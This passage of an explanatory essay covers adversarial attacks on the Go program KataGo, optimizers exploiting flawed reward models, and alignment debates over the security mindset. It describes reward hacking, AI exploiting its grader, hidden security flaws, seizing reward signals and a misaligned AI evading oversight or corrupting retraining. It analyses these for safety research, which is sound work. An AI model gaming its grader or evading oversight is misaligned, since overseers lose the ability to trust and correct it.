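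The defences did make attacks harder. The program from the nine rounds beat the earlier attackers in the series, and the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the program searched 4,096 positions. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the program searched 16 times as many. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the performance a program can guarantee, but an attack may fail only because the attacker's training got stuck.

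Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker took little computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The team suggests that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, if researchers could find new attacks with less computing.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made some progress by combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In games that started from 24 openings with a ring already in place, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, the test that the earlier defences had failed.

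KataGo itself switched to transformers between July and September 2026. Its website describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but gives no results against trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed, so the change may not have removed the flaw.

Tseng and colleagues also suggested training a population of different players instead of one program that plays against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The resulting players were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a new attacker still learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

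### A flaw that ordinary players almost never met

People had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before them. Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggests why. The network seems to have learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, which counts some points repeatedly when the group forms a large ring. The shortcut works on "99.9%+ of the data in natural games", and even when it is unsound, the group often survives. Self-play therefore put little pressure on the network to learn a more difficult method.

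KataGo's typical performance is the right measure for someone who wants a practice partner. Suppose it wins 99.9% of games against ordinary players and 3% against people who use the attack. If one opponent in 1,000 uses it, KataGo still wins 99.8% of its games.

The average win rate is less useful to a website that offers a prize for beating the program. The prize would attract people who know the attack, and if they made up a tenth of the opponents, KataGo's overall win rate would fall to about 90%. Publishing a flaw can have a similar effect. After Wang and colleagues described this one, other people used it to beat several leading programs, and online players found new versions of the ring. The record from 2019 to 2022 was accurate, but it came from games against opponents who didn't know about the flaw.

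### When the victim is a judge

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that such flaws matter even if no hostile person looks for them. Developers often train an AI system using a second system, such as a reward model, that scores its work. Training moves the first system towards whatever the second scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. The essay therefore describes their relationship as "inherently adversarial", although neither needs to intend any harm. Even simple optimization methods can find inputs that fool much more complicated networks.

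On this view, the danger depends on whether training rewards the system for fooling the judge. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when a learned reward model supplies the training signal, and as low to medium when a system only imitates human demonstrations, because the system then gains nothing from a judge's errors. It also rates the risk as low to medium for a tool that only inspects the finished system. But if developers keep changing the training until the system passes inspection, they are also searching for the tool's errors, much as researchers can overfit to a test set.

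The story-writing experiments described earlier fit this argument, since one model got worse as it kept training on a learned judge's verdicts, although nobody was trying to defeat the judge. But when Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model greatly overrated, they found little that a policy could profitably exploit.

### Defeat and approval

The Go attacker earns its reward when KataGo loses, which is what KataGo's designer wants to avoid. But a system trained on a judge's scores earns its reward when the judge approves, and the judge may approve because the work is good.

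A new program could also be trained using KataGo's estimate of its winning chances as the reward, instead of actual wins. The successful attacker's strategy would score very poorly, because KataGo estimates that attacker's chance of winning at less than 1% for most of the game. The new program might instead learn to build large rings of its own, since KataGo overrates them. It would then be exploiting the same flaw as the attacker, but by earning high rewards for positions that are weaker than KataGo estimates.

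So an optimizer rewarded for approval searches for work that the judge overrates. It gains nothing when the judge rejects good work, though a saboteur might. An overrated answer is harmless if good answers score higher and training finds them, as in the second version of the example with 1,000 outputs.

The two goals lead to similar behaviour when fooling the judge is the easiest way to win its approval. Suppose a judge gives full marks to correct answers and to one kind of wrong answer, which a model initially produces once in 1,000 attempts. If the model gets an easy question right half the time, and training makes both kinds of answer more common by the same factor, correct answers remain 500 times as common as the wrong ones that fool the judge. On a hard question that the model gets right once in a million attempts, the same training leaves those wrong answers 1,000 times as common as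 correct ones.

An attacker could in principle have beaten KataGo by playing better Go, but that would probably have taken far more computation than finding a flaw. This suggests that a judge's worst-case weaknesses matter most on tasks that the system can't yet do well, or where good work takes much more effort than work that merely looks good. Where honest work is easy and scores at least as well, the danger is smaller than the Go results suggest.

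They may also overstate it because Wang and colleagues gave their attacker advantages that a model trained on a judge's scores usually lacks. The attacker could consult KataGo's network while planning, and nothing kept it close to normal play. A language model usually starts out competent, and developers often penalize it for moving far from its original behaviour. A similar penalty might have ruled out the attacker's bizarre strategy, which loses to amateurs. But a model can sometimes raise its score gradually by exaggerating a feature the judge rewards, and then it doesn't need to learn from a series of weaker judges first.

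The harm also depends on which mistakes the reward model makes. FAR.AI imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block after seeing certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone could waste the passengers' time by putting up the stickers, and a car that learned to look for them would waste it on its own. In both cases, the reward model would still penalize crashing.

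An attack on a judge can still be a useful safety test. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that if someone trying to cause a failure can't, it won't happen by chance either. The same applies to a proxy optimizer if the attacker searched at least as thoroughly as the optimizer does. But a successful attack shows only that a failure is possible, not that training for approval would lead to it. To find that out, developers can train a system on the judge's scores and have people or an independent judge check the highest-scoring outputs.

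If this check reveals a problem, FAR.AI suggests correcting the judge, returning the system to an earlier version and training it again. The judge then only needs to avoid being fooled repeatedly in the same way. Tseng and colleagues' results offer some support, since blocking a known attack took few resources. But their separately trained attacker found another version of the ring against a victim that had been through nine rounds of correction. Developers would therefore need to check the retrained system's highest-scoring outputs as well as confirm that the old trick no longer works.

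## The argument over security thinking in AI alignment

FAR.AI's description of training against a judge as "inherently adversarial" is part of a longer argument about whether people who build AI systems should think like security engineers. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) illustrates this way of thinking with an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. A friend was surprised that the company would mail live ants to a buyer. Schneier was more interested that it would mail them to anyone whose address the buyer wrote on the card. When he heard about a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

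According to Schneier, engineers think about how to make things work, while security experts think about how to make them fail. Several readers replied that good engineers think about failure too. Another reader pointed out that engineers mostly prepare for floods, lightning and heavy loads, whereas security experts prepare for failures that someone causes on purpose.

### Rare flaws and strong search

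Yudkowsky argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, needs a similar mindset. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, only one in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, so the program will practically never receive a bad one at random, even at a billion inputs per second. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to find one.

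Like Garrabrant, Yudkowsky stresses that strong optimization can find such rare cases even when nobody is hostile.

Finding a rare flaw doesn't require hostility, but a strong search isn't enough without a score that rewards the flaw and some path towards it, such as a series of small improvements. The Go attackers, for example, had to practise against weaker versions of KataGo first. Suppose a search examines 10²⁰ inputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. If bad inputs tend to score no better than others, the chance of keeping a bad one is still one in 10²³⁰⁰. Even if bad inputs score best, a blind search will almost certainly miss them, because 10²⁰ is a negligible share of the possibilities.

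MIRI's dialogue also distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia". An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines ways to steal a file of passwords and blocks each one, perhaps by encrypting the file and hiding the key. But if the computer can recover the passwords, an attacker might be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compare with a scrambled login attempt but that nobody can easily unscramble. This design no longer relies on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

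Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. He argues that its designers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it could improve. His general rule is never to run a search that will hurt you if it finds something. Taken literally, this would forbid most training on rewards, since almost every proxy ranks some worse policy above a better one. The rule is easier to follow as advice to remove any assumption a design can do without.

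*AI safety mindset*, from Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, compares cryptography with bridge building. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent could think of. Because a record of failed attacks can't prove that the next one will fail, cryptographers presume that a new scheme is flawed until it has survived sustained attack.

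Arbital's main AI examples involve systems that optimize a proxy for what their designers want, rather than enemies. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximizes a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal, but Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of it. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. But it could score far better by creating encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key, which would make seemingly random data trivial to compress. A designer can discover both problems by asking which behavior would score highest.

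### Training does not think back

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that intuitions from computer security don't transfer well to machine learning. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or double its size without redesigning anything else, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. This is good evidence that neural networks tolerate arbitrary changes, but weaker evidence about changes that someone has searched for. The Go program KataGo played superbly against ordinary opponents but lost to opponents trained to beat it.

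Pope's second argument is that the training process is not an adversary. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers soon learn to use the other 1%, and the measure becomes almost useless. But when a training method produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, the training process won't adapt to make the method fail next time. Pope agrees that users who try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules are real adversaries. He also agrees that a misaligned AI could "think back" by working out how to get around its designers' precautions, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate.

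This argument, like Roughgarden's objection to the "Murphy's Law" model, is strong when the process that selects the cases doesn't respond to the design. But a 99% success rate is reassuring only if failures are few or mild. If developers use the method for 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be misaligned.

Someone who debated the point with Pope agreed that training is neutral, but described it as a search for a program that scores well on a chosen objective and dataset. That search can produce a program that reasons in response to its designers. On this view, designers need the security mindset when they choose the objective and the data, before any adversary exists. Arbital similarly concedes that an AI won't be an adversary if everything goes right, but argues that getting everything right requires scrutiny similar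 to that needed to defend against an adversary.

Pope and the critic still disagreed about how many plausible choices of objective and data would produce an aligned system. The critic thought most would fail. Pope thought large pretrained models had already brought enormous progress, because they start with sensible assumptions about what a limited set of examples is meant to teach.

### When a safety assumption is false

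*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to justify the security mindset without supposing that anyone wants to cause harm. Every safety plan depends on assumptions about the data, the learning process and what the system can learn from them. If one of these assumptions is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover that it is false, or to discover something that follows from its being false. The designers would then be safer with a less capable learner, so their plan is in conflict with the learner's ability even if the learner has no hostile goal.

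One illustration is an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for small adult populations. Some groups became less fertile, as a hopeful observer might have expected, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Selection could favor any trait that kept the adult population small, whether or not the observer would have hoped for it.

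The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which supervisors train an AI programmer far more skilled than they are. They reward good performance and penalize any security flaw they find. If the AI writes a flaw that they can't detect, it gets the full reward, and training reinforces whatever produced that code. Clean code would get the full reward too, so training favours the hidden flaw only if the flawed code is easier to produce or performs better on the supervisors' tests.

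One reader objected that it needn't matter whether a system discovers its designers' false assumption. A nuclear reactor can fail because its designers were wrong, even though it understands nothing, and an intelligent system might notice such a mistake and do nothing about it. The essay's author replied that the important assumptions are about the learner itself, such as what it will and won't learn from training.

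That reply doesn't fully answer the second half of the objection. Suppose developers filter a model's training data to remove instructions for making a poison, assuming the model then can't provide them. A strong model might work out the missing steps from general chemistry, whereas a weak one couldn't. The developers would have reason to prefer the weak model, as the essay predicts. But the strong model's knowledge does harm only if someone asks for the instructions or the model has a use for them. The argument shows that capability can expose a false assumption, but not that the learner will look for the most harmful way to exploit it.

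### Approval-seekers and agents with values

Many alignment proposals pair an AI that suggests plans with a grader that scores them. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that such designs create an unnecessary contest between the two if the AI's own goal is a high grade. He called such an AI a grader-optimizer. His criticism is of the trained agent's goal, not the use of a grader during training.

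Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. The other values hard work itself. While both are young, they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he learns more about his mother's judgement, including its errors. If she is attracted to the gym teacher, she may unconsciously rate plans higher if they involve time near the teacher, so the child spends more time there and less on schoolwork. With enough intelligence, he might find meaningless scribbles that would persuade her to give him an enormous score. The second child has no reason to look for such tricks, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

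Turner uses "values" to mean influences on decisions that operate in particular situations. Someone who values candy may notice it in a shop, plan a detour to buy it when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. They would still like candy if they stopped salivating at the word. They also don't search for the image that would most strongly excite the part of their brain that recognizes candy. Turner concludes that values direct the search for plans and are not its target, so they don't have to give the right answer on every input an adversary could construct. Pope makes the related point that extreme pain or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but that people try to avoid such situations.

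The number of plans an agent compares also matters. Suppose all the available plans are equally good and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. If it picks the best-looking of three plans, it overestimates that plan by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a million plans, it overestimates by about 4.9. Turner notes that people usually consider a few plans similar to ones that have worked before. He also expects an agent that can reflect on its own thinking to avoid searches likely to fool it, since an agent that wants to make diamonds will make fewer if it deceives itself.

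Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the same problem returns when designers try to give an agent the right values. The mother might end up with a child who values difficult challenges, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who want an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. The AI may then learn to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its intelligence, without needing to fool itself or anyone else.

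Turner answered that imperfect values can still lead to good results, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches for the highest grade. Shah agreed that values needn't be perfect, but he distinguished a diamond-maker that lacks one useful habit from one that pursues the wrong object. The candy example suits Turner's argument because losing a habit doesn't change the desire for candy.

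Shah also thought Turner was demanding too much of graders, because a grader needs to withstand only the plans that the AI can find. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and it could keep the AI from becoming more intelligent until the grader had improved too. Trainers who want to instil good values need much of the same ability, or they will reward the picture by mistake.

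After training, the two kinds of agent still differ, because only the grader-optimizer gains from the grader's mistakes. But an agent with values can also face hard cases. In one of Shah's examples, a diamond-making AI discovers a cheaper process that leaves impurities, and has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Turner acknowledged that one value can mislead another. For example, a person's desire for a gold laptop may lead them to see the purchase as a way to help the economy.

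### Cheap fakes and two meanings of robustness

An online discussion in 2023 considered whether the safety properties of powerful AI must withstand adversarial pressure. The person who started it thought this was the wrong starting point, since a system that tries to break its own safety properties is already unsafe. One reply was that any agent that searches for plans puts such pressure on its own goals. Suppose a diamond-making AI also counts "Liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make, as diamonds. A thorough search for the highest-value plan will choose Liemonds, which is the correct choice by the AI's own goals.

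Another participant doubted that the AI would ever think of looking for obscure errors in its idea of a diamond. During training, it learned methods that worked for real diamonds, such as studying geology or visiting jewellers, and those methods lead to more diamonds. The participant compared this with choosing pictures by how strongly a program recognizes them as faces. A search through all possible images would probably find meaningless patterns that fool the program. But the participant predicted that if a generator that normally draws faces produced 10,000 pictures, the five with the highest scores would still show faces.

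The critic replied that intelligent agents invent things they have never encountered, as Nikola Tesla did with electric motors. Someone who values saving lives might decide to preserve people's heads so that computers could simulate their minds later. That person's experience of saving lives never involved simulations, but a general ability to plan can lead them to the idea.

The two positions differ over how often the agent will think of a fake. Suppose one in a million of the plans it generates leads to Liemonds, and the agent always chooses such a plan when it finds one. If it compares ten plans for each decision, the chance that it chooses Liemonds at least once in 100 decisions is 0.1%. If it compares 10,000 plans each time, the chance is 63%. A generator of ordinary plans therefore protects well against this error in a small search, but much less in a large or repeated one. Gao and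 colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their language models started from ordinary text and the gold score still fell after enough optimization.

A separate comment suggested that "adversarial robustness" can mean two things. In the stronger sense, the true objective stays high even when an opponent raises the proxy while trying to lower the true objective. In the weaker sense, strong selection on the proxy also selects strongly for the true objective. The second version of the example with 1,000 outputs meets the weaker standard, because searching all the outputs for the highest proxy score finds an excellent one. It fails the stronger standard because an opponent who needs a proxy score of at least 8.5 can choose the exploit.

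The same commenter added that the weaker standard may be almost as demanding if the proxy and the true objective compete for a limited resource. An agent that follows only the reward will neglect unmeasured work such as safety checks, as in Wang and Huang's model, and so will a saboteur. But the saboteur would also look for ways to cause an accident, so a design that copes with neglect might still not cope with sabotage.

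### Different reasons for assuming the worst

In 2021, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, listed reasons for worst-case thinking after noticing that he had confused two of them. One is that something really is optimizing against the designer, and the other is that most of the systems training could produce may be bad.

The distinction affects how much a partial fix is worth. Suppose a safety check has ten loopholes and the designers close nine. If each loophole independently has a 1% chance of letting an accident through, the total risk falls from about 10% to 1%. But if a misaligned AI can find all the loopholes, it will use the tenth, and the designers have gained almost nothing. Shlegeris applies typical-case analysis to training and worst-case analysis to a misaligned AI that training has already produced. If half the systems that training might find are aligned,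 the designers have about an even chance of getting an aligned one. Those odds would be frightening, but they are a typical-case estimate, and disputing them means arguing about the proportion of aligned systems.

Researchers who want a general solution can be justified in assuming an adversary who may not exist. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, although most people have no such eavesdropper. A method that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions, and if no method works, researchers learn that they need some other protection. The worst case is therefore worth studying when it can be solved, but one reader of Shlegeris's list warned that most worst-case assumptions in machine learning make the problem impossible. This reader expected solutions based on realistic assumptions to extend further than pessimists think.

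**Ease of analysis** is a more limited reason for using the worst case. Finding the design with the best guarantee can be simpler than finding the one with the best average, because only the worst input matters. But finding an acceptable design is harder when designs are judged by their worst input. The minimum can't exceed the average, so a design that is acceptable on its worst input is also acceptable on average, while the reverse often fails. An easy analysis can also give a useless answer, as in the car sale, where every mechanism guarantees zero.

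A small risk can matter when the stakes are high, even though it remains unlikely. If an accident would cost $1 million and has a probability of 0.1%, a designer who considers only average costs should pay up to $1,000 to prevent it. Treating the accident as inevitable would justify paying almost $1 million. Shlegeris also considers where effort has the greatest effect. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses, a small amount of progress raises that chance about 25 times as much when it is at 50% as when it is at 1% or 99%. People who think the overall risk is low should therefore plan for situations worse than they expect, while those who think it is high should plan for better ones.

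Wide uncertainty often means there are many ways to fail. If 100 independent problems each have a 1% chance of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, so it makes sense to work through a list of problems that are each unlikely. One reader described a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each worked exactly 95% of the time and failed independently, all twelve would be working only about 54% of the time. People also tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. These are reasons to raise an estimate of the risk, but they don't justify replacing that estimate with the worst outcome imaginable.

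### When average performance is enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, uses worst-case reasoning as a research method. He proposes a way to train an AI, looks for a plausible story in which it leads to disaster, and changes the proposal if he finds one, even if the story is unlikely. This resembles the cryptographers' approach, and its value depends on whether it leads to methods that developers can use.

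Christiano has also described a setting where developers can ignore the worst case for individual decisions. *Low-stakes alignment* assumes that no single decision matters much and that developers can retrain a system before its mistakes add up to irreversible harm. They can then train it on the decisions it actually faces, without anticipating every difficult one.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a change in its surroundings makes 1% of them wrong. If each mistake costs $10 and developers retrain the system after a day, the loss is $1,000, even if nobody foresaw the change. But if one of the mistakes disables the retraining, the losses continue, and the average cost of the first day's mistakes is a poor guide to the danger. The setting therefore requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

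Christiano introduced the low-stakes assumption to isolate a simpler part of alignment, not to forecast how people will use powerful AI. The assumption removes the need to prepare for unfamiliar situations in advance, but leaves the problem of choosing an objective that rewards the right behaviour. If supervisors can't recognize security flaws, retraining on their judgements may reinforce those flaws, however small each one is.

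### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are partly about words. Pope and his critics agreed that training has no intentions, so calling it "adversarial" or "neutral" doesn't change what anyone should expect it to do. Turner judged success by whether an agent works against its own goals, while Shah judged it by whether the agent works against its designers' goals. An agent that wants to make pictures of diamonds, when its designers wanted real ones, can work against their goals without working against its own.

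Whether training produces agents that aim at their graders is an empirical question. Turner wrote in 2022 that he didn't expect to get grader-optimizers. Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 increasingly acted on its beliefs about the grader counts against that expectation, at least for training without safety measures. The finding doesn't show that o3 sought the highest grade above all else, the extreme case Turner described. Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model a new way to fool its grader, telling it plainly that the result would be worthless to users, and recording how often it used the method as training continued.

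Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support their case for catastrophe with theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they were answering critics of their own work, who say it will destroy the world. But the complaint fairly describes much of this literature, including optimistic arguments. Turner's two children and the diamond-makers are thought experiments, and Pope's evidence that ChatGPT would avoid being tricked included the model's own statements, which are weak evidence of what it would do.

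Researchers can also measure whether stronger search leads a model to plans unlike those its developers checked it on, and how often those plans are harmful. Developers can test how quickly they notice and correct mistakes. Anthropic's main search for unauthorized access missed one of the four cases that Anthropic eventually reported. This is a reason for caution about Christiano's low-stakes assumption, because developers can't retrain a system to avoid a mistake they haven't found.
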